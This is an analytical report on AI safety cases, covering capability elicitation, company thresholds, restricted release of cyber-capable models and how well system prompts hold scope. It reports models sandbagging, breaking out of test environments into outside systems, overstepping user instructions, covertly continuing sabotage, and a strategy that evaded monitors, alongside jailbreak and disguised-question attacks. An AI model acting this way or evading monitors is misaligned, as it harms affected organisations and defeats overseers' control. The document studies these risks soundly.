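Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a system's absolute capabilities from its contextual ones, and add a category between them called reachable capabilities. These are everything the system can do now, plus everything it could do with affordances it could obtain from its present position. Their example is GPT-4, which may be unable to add two six-digit numbers unaided. If it can browse the web, it can find and use an online calculator, so six-digit addition is a reachable capability even though nobody gave it a calculator.

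Suppose the pharmacy's engineers run one model in three set-ups.

| Capabilities | No code execution | Code execution, no internet | Code execution and internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual (what it can do now) | Write a Python script for someone else to run | Run the script and correct it | Run the script on data from websites |
| Reachable (what it could get to from here) | See the results, if a customer runs the script and pastes them back | Use programs it builds from software on the machine | Use programs it downloads and online services it signs up for |
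| Absolute (what it could do with any affordances) | Same in all three | Same in all three | Same in all three |

Tests of a model without code execution are poor evidence about the same model with code execution and internet access, yet an engineer can turn both on by changing a setting. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors examine any decision to expand a system's affordances. They include wider release, since it exposes the system to more people and more software. But they would also match the amount of auditing to both capabilities and affordances, so a strong model would need less auditing in a closed setting than on the open internet. To that extent, they agree with the York group that context matters.

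No test can fully measure absolute capabilities, because they include what a system could do with tools that nobody has invented. Evaluators rely on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and extra training to bring out as much of a model's ability as they can. This shows only that the model has at least a certain level of ability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company manages severe risks, treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. Arguing that a model cannot do something requires an upper bound, and this mismatch causes most of the difficulty.

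### An inability argument step by step

An inability argument has to hold even if the system has no safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could build such an argument for cyberattacks. It breaks the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into smaller claims that evaluators can test.

1. **Risk model.** The developer specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit security flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer starts with the easiest attacks that could do unacceptable harm, on the reasoning that a model too weak to help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere.
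2. **Proxy tasks.** Evaluators can't attack a real power grid, so they use capture-the-flag exercises, security puzzles in which the solver has to retrieve a hidden string of characters. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them.
3. **Scoring.** Ideally, evaluators first measure how people at different skill levels perform with nothing but an internet search. The model crosses the line if it raises the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up.
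4. **Evaluation.** The most demanding standard is to elicit as well as anyone can. Evaluators refine their prompts, connect a web browser and other tools, and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. They also add scaffolding, software that lets a model plan and act over many steps. They keep going until they see no spurious failures and further effort brings little improvement.
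5. **Margin.** The developer sets the line conservatively, below the level at which the model would be dangerous, so that some improvement after release does not make it dangerous at once.

Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", which are ways the argument could fail. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly. A government may use a private collection of security flaws to train the model better than the evaluators could. The model may also sandbag, or underperform on purpose. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes the possibility more seriously in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation of the report that these capabilities may be stronger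 than the company believes.

A model's failure at easy attacks also looks like weak evidence that it would fail at harder ones. Language models have uneven abilities, and one that fails at a task an apprentice finds simple may still succeed at one an expert finds hard. A developer would therefore need to test some of the harder attacks too.

It is also impossible to write a proxy task for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, the template relies on monitoring after release and on a plan to take the model offline quickly. So even a developer who argues that a model is unable to cause harm depends partly on controls that have to keep working after release. A developer can't take a model offline once people have downloaded it.

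### How large a margin has to be

The margin in Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case covers a year of improvements in scaffolding and prompting, as well as further training that uses over 10 per cent of the compute (the amount of calculation) used for the model's initial training.

Whether that is enough depends on how much people can add to a finished model. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed the techniques available at the time and converted their benefits into a common unit. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores higher once it has a calculator, and a model without one would have needed compute C′ to reach the same score. The calculator's "compute-equivalent gain" is then C′/C. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less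 than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a small model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about twenty times as much compute to train. Telling a model to think step by step improved results on many benchmarks as much as using more than 9 times the training compute would have. This needed no extra training, but each answer took about ten times as much compute to produce.

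These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments themselves, and they warn that some of the large models used for comparison were undertrained, which exaggerates the gains. The improvements were also often confined to one field, but a narrow improvement in a dangerous field is enough to defeat an inability argument. In another of their cases, researchers fine-tuned a language model on carefully cleaned scientific papers, using about 10 per cent of the original training compute. The 8-billion-parameter version then outperformed an ordinary 540-billion-parameter model on the hardest mathematics benchmarks. Buhl and colleagues' allowance for further training is about the same size, so an allowance measured in compute is a poor guide to how much specialised training can improve a model in one subject. Davidson and colleagues propose a "safety buffer", with protective measures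 that start below the capability level developers consider hazardous.

Step-by-step reasoning and tool use are now standard in frontier models, so the 2023 figures should not be added to today's scores. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer measurement. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, let models read and write more tokens, or pieces of text, in each attempt at a task, submit answers repeatedly, and summarise earlier work when it grew too long. On five of their benchmarks, they compared the results with those at the token budgets evaluators usually allow.

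| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
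| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only twelve problems. The cybersecurity results matter more for inability arguments. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, the kind that Goemans and colleagues use as proxies, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, so a model that failed might have succeeded with more tokens. Newer models also tended to benefit more from large budgets, so a test with a fixed budget can understate their abilities by more than it understated those of earlier models. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple, so a determined attacker could probably get more out of the same models.

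The margin also depends on what other developers release. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports experiments in which stronger models wrote scaffolding for weaker ones, raising the weaker models' scores without changing their weights. GPT-5.4-mini, the weaker of the two target models, gained more than Gemini-3.5-flash. The tests measured reasoning about other people's beliefs and goals, and on one test the scaffolding exploited the structure of the questions, so the gains may not extend to cyberattacks. If they do, a forecast based on how quickly human programmers have improved scaffolding will be too low, because models released next year will also write scaffolding for this year's models.

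The Carnegie Endowment paper argues against regulating models by themselves because scaffolding and computing power also matter. Evaluators can address this by testing a model inside the best system they can build, with the budget of a serious attacker. Such testing is expensive and can be dangerous. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models under test had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

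### Thresholds in company policies

Large AI companies set capability thresholds in their safety policies, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger protection. The company argues that a model below a threshold can't do the harm in question, but once a model passes it, the company has to show that its safeguards are good enough.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies as they stood that December. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, found capability thresholds in nine of them and a commitment to elicit models' full capabilities in seven. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. "Critical" capability brings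 a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards even during development, so a promise to keep the model inside the company is not enough.

Regulators have also adopted the idea. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk.

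Anthropic has since made its thresholds less decisive. The version of its policy adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model.) In August Anthropic also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Since companies write and revise their own thresholds, anyone comparing verdicts from different years has to check whether the thresholds have changed.

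OpenAI and Anthropic have both treated uncertain results as a reason for caution. OpenAI's governance framework says the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. According to a note on the Claude Opus 4 *System card*, Anthropic released that model under stricter safeguards in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would give people meaningful help with biological weapons. This is a sensible response to tests that provide only lower bounds on capability. It also means that a developer can become unable to rely on an inability argument before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous.

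### After the threshold

Buhl and colleagues predicted in 2024 that inability arguments would eventually stop working. If capabilities kept growing, systems would cross the thresholds and developers would have to argue that the dangerous abilities would not lead to harm. This happened in biology and cybersecurity in 2026.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, Anthropic treats the model as able to give meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. For this level, the company no longer argues that the model is incapable and relies on expanded safeguards instead. It still argues that the model falls short of CB-2, which concerns novel weapons and would require a model to replace rare experts. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos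 5.1, and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold.

This second argument can be no stronger than the verdict on Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, published three weeks earlier, says the company holds that verdict "with some uncertainty". If the evaluators missed something in Mythos 5.1, they may have carried the mistake over to Opus 5.5. Comparing models is still a reasonable way to save effort when the new model is clearly weaker. In June Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 5 below its threshold for automated AI research because it did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation.

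A critic can also dispute how hard the evaluators tried. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected to conclusions Anthropic drew from experiments in which that model failed. In a 24-hour study that cost $10,000, the model was idle for eight hours. Mowshowitz argued that no smart user would allow this, and that "what matters is what a smart user can elicit". This is a strong objection to any inability argument that relies on failures a competent person could have prevented. It is weaker if the model keeps making errors that its user would need expert knowledge to notice.

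A developer that relies on safeguards also needs a safety margin in them, which means that some legitimate requests get blocked. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily chose a wider margin against jailbreaks in cybersecurity while it tried to reduce false alarms from its classifiers, the programs that detect and block risky requests. It had already found its biology safeguards too broad. Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on another model, Claude Fable 5, by about 85 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*), but continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could be used for good or harm.

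On 7 August, OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI said a model reaches Critical, the company's highest cyber threshold, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its testing and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

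The company was also dealing with an earlier incident, in which other OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, reported that by 18 August OpenAI had added monitoring designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, remained on hold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the monitoring carries a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, and OpenAI also decided to revise the Preparedness Framework itself.

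On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. Assessing the most that Astra could do had given OpenAI a warning, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections. But the assessment could not give a reason to think that releasing Astra was safe. For that, OpenAI relied on safeguards against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that these safeguards might mistakenly stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

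OpenAI described what Astra can do "with the right tools and access". A safety case for such a model therefore has to say who will have those tools and what they may do with them, which again limits the claim to a stated deployment. OpenAI planned a version of Astra for general use but decided to limit access to its most powerful cyber tools.

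## The case for restricting who may use a model

OpenAI's decision to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools is an example of restricted release, in which a developer gives a model, or some of its functions, only to selected users or for selected purposes. The pharmacy chain lets anyone talk to its assistant and tries to control what it does, whereas a developer using restricted release lets approved users ask for much more and tries to keep everyone else out. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It released the model in stages, from the smallest version to the largest, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text.

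The case for restriction is strongest in computer security. Attackers can't misuse a model without access to it. The same model can help software companies find flaws in their own products, and a company that gets it first may be able to fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. A developer with a short list of known customers can also watch how they use the model and cut off anyone who abuses it.

Anyone who makes this case accepts that the model is dangerous in the wrong hands. In the formula for leaks, harm outside the scope is therefore assumed to be high, so the safety claim depends almost entirely on the leak rate. Here, the leak rate is the share of use by people, or for purposes, that the developer did not approve.

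### The restricted releases of 2026

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic attributed this to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic said it would offer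 models of this class more widely once it had safeguards that block their most dangerous outputs.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, improving the representation of power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

Soon afterwards Anthropic launched Mythos 5, again for a restricted group, and Fable 5 for general use. Bove (2026) explains in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable has the same underlying capabilities as Mythos but more safeguards. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would disable both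 models for every customer to be sure of complying. As far as Anthropic could tell, the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable.

The effects on defenders were uneven. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers of Mythos Preview, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept their access, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost it.

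On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group that Bove puts at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers approved by the Trump administration, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI had judged that Sol did not reach its Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had limited the preview at the government's request and hoped to release the model broadly within weeks. The company did not want this process to become the default, partly because the process keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing companies one by one without any law or process. On 30 June Anthropic announced that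 the government had relaxed its controls, and it restored Fable 5 worldwide and Mythos 5 to its restricted group.

In August OpenAI moved towards tiers of access that security professionals can apply for. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) justified this by saying that attackers would soon use AI at scale and defenders had little time left to prepare. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, offers Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The higher tier, Daybreak Red, offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for tasks such as finding unknown flaws and building working attacks from them.

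According to OpenAI figures reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, ordinary Sol complied with 1.5 per cent of a set of requests typical of security researchers, Sol under Daybreak Blue with 2.0 per cent and GPT-5.6-Cyber with 95.0 per cent. Since removing the outside guardrails made so little difference, most of Sol's refusals on these requests probably come from its training. The access restriction that matters for such work is therefore the one on Daybreak Red.

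Google followed on 30 September. It temporarily withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Schenck (2026) reported in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that the first users were a very limited group of testers working on cyber defence, and that access would widen once Google was convinced the model was robust enough. Paying developers and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan would get access next, but there was no date for a general launch, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model was available to everyone. The restriction had lasted 13 days, and many organisations take longer than that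 to install a software update.

Anthropic changed its system on 6 October. Security professionals can now apply for one of three tiers, all of which include the company's most capable models with fewer blocks on cyber work. Members of Project Glasswing move into a tier called Specialized Access.

### How restriction enters a risk argument

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day as Project Glasswing, assesses whether Mythos Preview might cause serious harm through autonomous actions. It excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. It examines six ways the model could cause harm, including by doing safety research badly on purpose, planting hidden weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of later models and copying its weights to an outside computer. It concludes that the overall risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models".

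Restricting who may use a model removes a large part of the problem early in a risk assessment. Because Mythos Preview is not generally available, Anthropic considers the risk from external use low enough to leave out of its assessment, and all six pathways it examines concern use inside the company.

This step assumes that the outside users remain few, but Anthropic had about 50 partners in April and added about 150 in June. It also assumes that few users means little harm, which is doubtful for these users. Anthropic describes the danger as a model that has powerful affordances inside an organisation and tampers with that organisation's systems. Glasswing puts the model to work on some of the most important software in the world. Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing critical defenders as the first users makes deliberate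 misuse less likely, but it also places the model where its own harmful actions would do the most damage.

Much of Anthropic's evidence that Mythos Preview lacks dangerous goals applies wherever the model runs, but its evidence about monitoring applies less easily outside the company. Internally, automated monitors cover a large share of the model's work as an agent, and researchers review about 50 of the most worrying cases a week. For external use, Anthropic says it often learns of strange behaviour through user feedback, emails and social media.

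Anthropic also relies on restricted access when it assesses the risk that AI agents could pass harmful plans to one another over the open internet, where there is less monitoring. It calls this risk low because Mythos Preview "is not very widely deployed", a reason that gets a little weaker each time Glasswing expands.

Anthropic does not rely on a boundary in the same way inside the company, where staff use Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent. The model has no permission to manage access controls, but it has the opportunity to take most of the actions in the six pathways, so Anthropic writes that "we cannot rely solely on limited affordances to rule out any of the pathways". It argues instead that the model is unlikely to attempt these actions and that monitoring and security would probably catch or stop most attempts.

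The first of these claims assumes that testing and early internal use have revealed any harmful tendencies the model has. In one exercise, Anthropic's alignment assessment missed a model that the company had deliberately made misaligned, though monitoring did catch the model's behaviour. Anthropic says that such a model would do no harm in current internal use, because nothing in that use triggers the behaviour, but that new tools or scaffolding might trigger it. This is a scope premise like the pharmacy's, except that the users are Anthropic's own staff.

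The claim about monitoring assumes that the model doesn't know the monitors' weak points. A tester from METR spent three weeks attacking the system and found a strategy that the monitors caught about 0 per cent of the time. The monitors caught 14 of the 15 attacks written by models. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to discover and exploit the gaps without being told about them, but acknowledges that its protection relies significantly on obscurity.

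Anthropic rates every mitigating factor in its summary of the six pathways as moderate or weak. Several moderate factors can add up to a strong case if they fail independently. But the model's likely lack of harmful intent is a mitigating factor in all six pathways, so a mistake about the model's tendencies would weaken the safety case for all of them at once, like the common cause failures that worry the York group.

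Restricting users does nothing about the risk of losing control of a model, because approved users are the ones who give it difficult goals and sensitive access. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, criticise policymakers for treating the model mainly as something criminals might misuse. They point out that an earlier version, asked to end one evaluation job, also shut down others, and that another posted internal code on a public website against the user's wishes. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions, and Anthropic describes the final one as greatly improved. Verma and Tkeshelashvili also cite tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview did not start sabotaging research on its own. When testers began a run with sabotage already under way, however, the model continued it at twice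 the rate of its predecessors, often covertly.

### Did the boundary around users hold?

The restriction on access to Mythos Preview seems to have failed on its first day. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private Discord channel had been using the model regularly since 7 April. The group had guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's naming habits, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) adds in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the guess drew on information stolen earlier from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data.

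The evidence of unauthorised access is good but incomplete. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed to Agence France-Presse that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems (*Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, Daily Sabah). The company said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond that vendor or affected its core systems. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.

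The users were only curious, which makes the leak less harmful but may also explain why it lasted. They stayed for two weeks, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that they still had access when Bloomberg published. A monitor that looks for attacks would have found little in their traffic. Monitoring how people use a model can therefore miss that some of them are unauthorized.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. A simple calculation supports this. If n people have access and each has an independent chance p of letting an outsider in, then

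P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each person with access independently has a one in a thousand chance of causing a leak. With 40 people, the chance of at least one leak is about 4 per cent. With 5,000 people, it is over 99 per cent. Vetting 50 organisations is much easier than vetting everyone who works for them, and adding another 150 organisations further increases the number of people with access. Lindner went further and said that China must already have the model too, but he offered no evidence beyond the ease of this breach.

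Restricted release is still useful after a single leak, because a handful of unauthorised users will usually do less harm than millions would. But the restriction is probably more effective against ordinary criminals than against governments, which can spend months getting an employee or contractor into a position with access to the model. Governments could also steal the model itself. Anthropic designed the security around its model weights to stop most non-state attackers, and says it cannot currently defend against nation-state attackers or sophisticated insiders.

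People can also use false accounts to get around restrictions. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to access Claude, which it does not sell in China, and of collecting millions of Claude's answers to train their own models. Those accounts reached models on general sale, whereas Daybreak has stricter checks, including identity verification, account monitoring and signed promises about use. A fraudster would therefore need a convincing identity and a plausible employer.

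Access restrictions also become harder to enforce as developers extend access to more users. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme under which security companies build the restricted models into their own products and services, which, according to TechRadar, they can then offer to their clients. More defenders benefit, but OpenAI depends partly on its partners to notice when a client is not what it claims to be.

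### When other models catch up

Even a perfectly enforced restriction protects little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, made this objection when the government shut down Fable 5 in June. He had reviewed Amazon's analysis of research on the model and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones, according to the Winnipeg Free Press's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. He thought withdrawing an American model on these grounds would only help China.

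Anthropic agreed. It had seen the jailbreak find a few simple, known flaws, and it said in its statement that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other models could do the same. This is compatible with the company's claim in April that its new model, Mythos Preview, was too dangerous to release. The April argument was about everything Mythos Preview could do, whereas the June argument was about the little that one jailbreak had extracted from Fable. Stamos's objection therefore counts against recalling Fable over that jailbreak, but has much less bearing on whether Anthropic should have restricted Mythos.

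In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and calls the project a fantastic piece of public relations. His denial seems too strong. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step attacks. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The Firefox comparison isn't a controlled test, since the browser versions differed and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. In a 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic grants that public models can already find large numbers of flaws, but claims that Mythos Preview is better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting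 them.

That advantage did not last long. On 26 June OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of how well models develop working attacks, while producing about a third as much text. Sol had the building blocks of attacks on two browsers but did not assemble a complete one by itself, so the models may still have differed on the hardest tasks.

Supporters of restricted release can accept all this, because they think a restriction only has to last long enough for defenders to benefit from it. Anthropic itself predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

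### Measuring the delay

The length of the delay depends on whose access one counts. For Mythos Preview, the clock starts on 7 April.

| Event | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|
| The Discord group gets in | Same day |
| Fable 5 goes on general release, with safeguards | About two months |
| Sol is competitive on ExploitBench, but open to only about 20 customers | 80 days |
| Many rivals have models of this class, by Anthropic's forecast | About 8 to 14 months |

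The delay that matters ends when an ordinary attacker can get the same ability from any source without anybody's approval, and none of these events quite marks that date. To find it, evaluators could choose a fixed set of tasks that Mythos Preview solved in April and run each new public model on them, including models that anyone can download. They would have to try jailbreaks too, since an attacker would, and give every model the same tools and a generous token budget. The first public model to match the April score would mark the end of the delay. Some tasks should be private, because developers may have trained on public ones.

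The value of the delay depends on how many flaws defenders fix in that time. Anthropic's May update covered its scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and 90.6 per cent were real. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, and 75 of them, about 14 per cent, had been patched. It had confirmed another 827 and was still preparing to report them.

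At that pace the delay would be far too short. Even if all 75 patches arrived in the six and a half weeks after launch, maintainers would need about two more years at that rate to patch the rest. Schneier is right that this is a serious weakness in the project's results. The pace was likely to improve, because most reports were still recent and industry convention allows 90 days before disclosure. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

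Anthropic also says that serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average. If the average covers only flaws that already have patches, it is too optimistic, because it leaves out the ones that have been waiting longest. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, so they estimate the share of patients who survive to each point in time. For Glasswing, this would mean tracking every reported flaw from the day of the report and plotting the share still open after 30, 90 or 180 days. A second curve should show when users installed the patch, since they aren't protected until they do.

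Restricting access would probably help some kinds of software much more than others. In three weeks, companies using a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 flaws, largely because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. Even a short head start could help such companies a lot, but a longer one may do little for a small open-source project with two overworked maintainers unless somebody also pays for the repairs.

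Finally, analysts could look back at the flaws that attackers later exploited and check which ones Glasswing partners had already found and fixed in other products. They would also need to estimate how many flaws attackers would have exploited if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April. Nobody can observe that number directly, but attacks after later releases would offer a comparison. Argon's 13-day restriction and the much longer one on Mythos could help show how quickly extra weeks stop helping, if Google and Anthropic publish comparable figures on repairs.

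## The case for making the model itself narrow

Restricted release controls who can use a model without changing what it can do. Some researchers would rather change the model itself so that it can't do useful work outside its scope, no matter who is asking. If the pharmacy's assistant had never learned Python and couldn't write about doses, the chain would have much less reason to worry about what its customers typed.

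Developers can give a model a narrow job by describing the job in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the customer's first message. This is cheaper than making the model itself narrow, but the case for narrower models starts from evidence that such instructions often fail.

### How well instructions hold

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 imaginary assistants, including a bank helper, a human-resources helper and a medical scheduler. Each assistant's system prompt described its role, what it should answer and what it must refuse. The prompts also included rules for resisting manipulation, a stock reply to off-topic questions and sample answers, which made them more careful than many real companies' prompts.

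Each assistant then faced three kinds of question. Fifty belonged to its job, and 3,351 were plainly off-topic exam questions from a standard benchmark. The third kind were the same exam questions, rewritten by a language model to look like part of the assistant's job but still have the same answer. Some of the results in English follow, in per cent.

| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
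|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 |

Most of the models that anyone can download answered disguised off-topic questions. Llama-3.3 answered about 96 per cent of them. Mistral answered far fewer, but it also refused more than a quarter of legitimate questions. The best closed models did well on all three measures, though Lei and colleagues also show an attack that got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer an off-topic coding question.

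How often an assistant leaks depends on its customers as well as its model. If 2 per cent of the pharmacy's sessions contained an off-topic question, and its model answered 5 per cent of those, as Claude Opus 4.1 did, then one session in a thousand would leak. At that rate, leaks caused about ten elevenths of the harm in the pharmacy's calculation. Leaks also tend to cluster. After Llama-3.3, acting as the human-resources helper, had answered one disguised question, its refusal rate on such questions fell from 69 per cent to 3 per cent, so a customer who gets such an assistant off topic once can probably keep it off topic.

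When researchers added a sentence after each question telling the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt, Llama-3.3 refused 85 per cent of the disguised questions and still accepted 98 per cent of the legitimate ones. The same sentence made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reject 43 per cent of legitimate questions. A developer can't copy the fix from one model to another without testing it again.

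Disguised exam questions are an artificial test, since few people will ask a pharmacy for help with a mathematics paper. But the most dangerous off-topic questions for the pharmacy don't have to be disguised, because a question about doses already sounds like an ordinary pharmacy question.

A medical study came closer to that problem. In the United States, software that gives doctors general information can escape regulation as a medical device, but software that gives specific treatment instructions, especially in an emergency, generally can't. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, told GPT-4 and Llama-3 to give only the unregulated kind of output. They presented scenarios from five medical specialties and ran each five times. In every run the model got a question about preventive care, then an emergency such as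 a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose, and then a plea from a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do.

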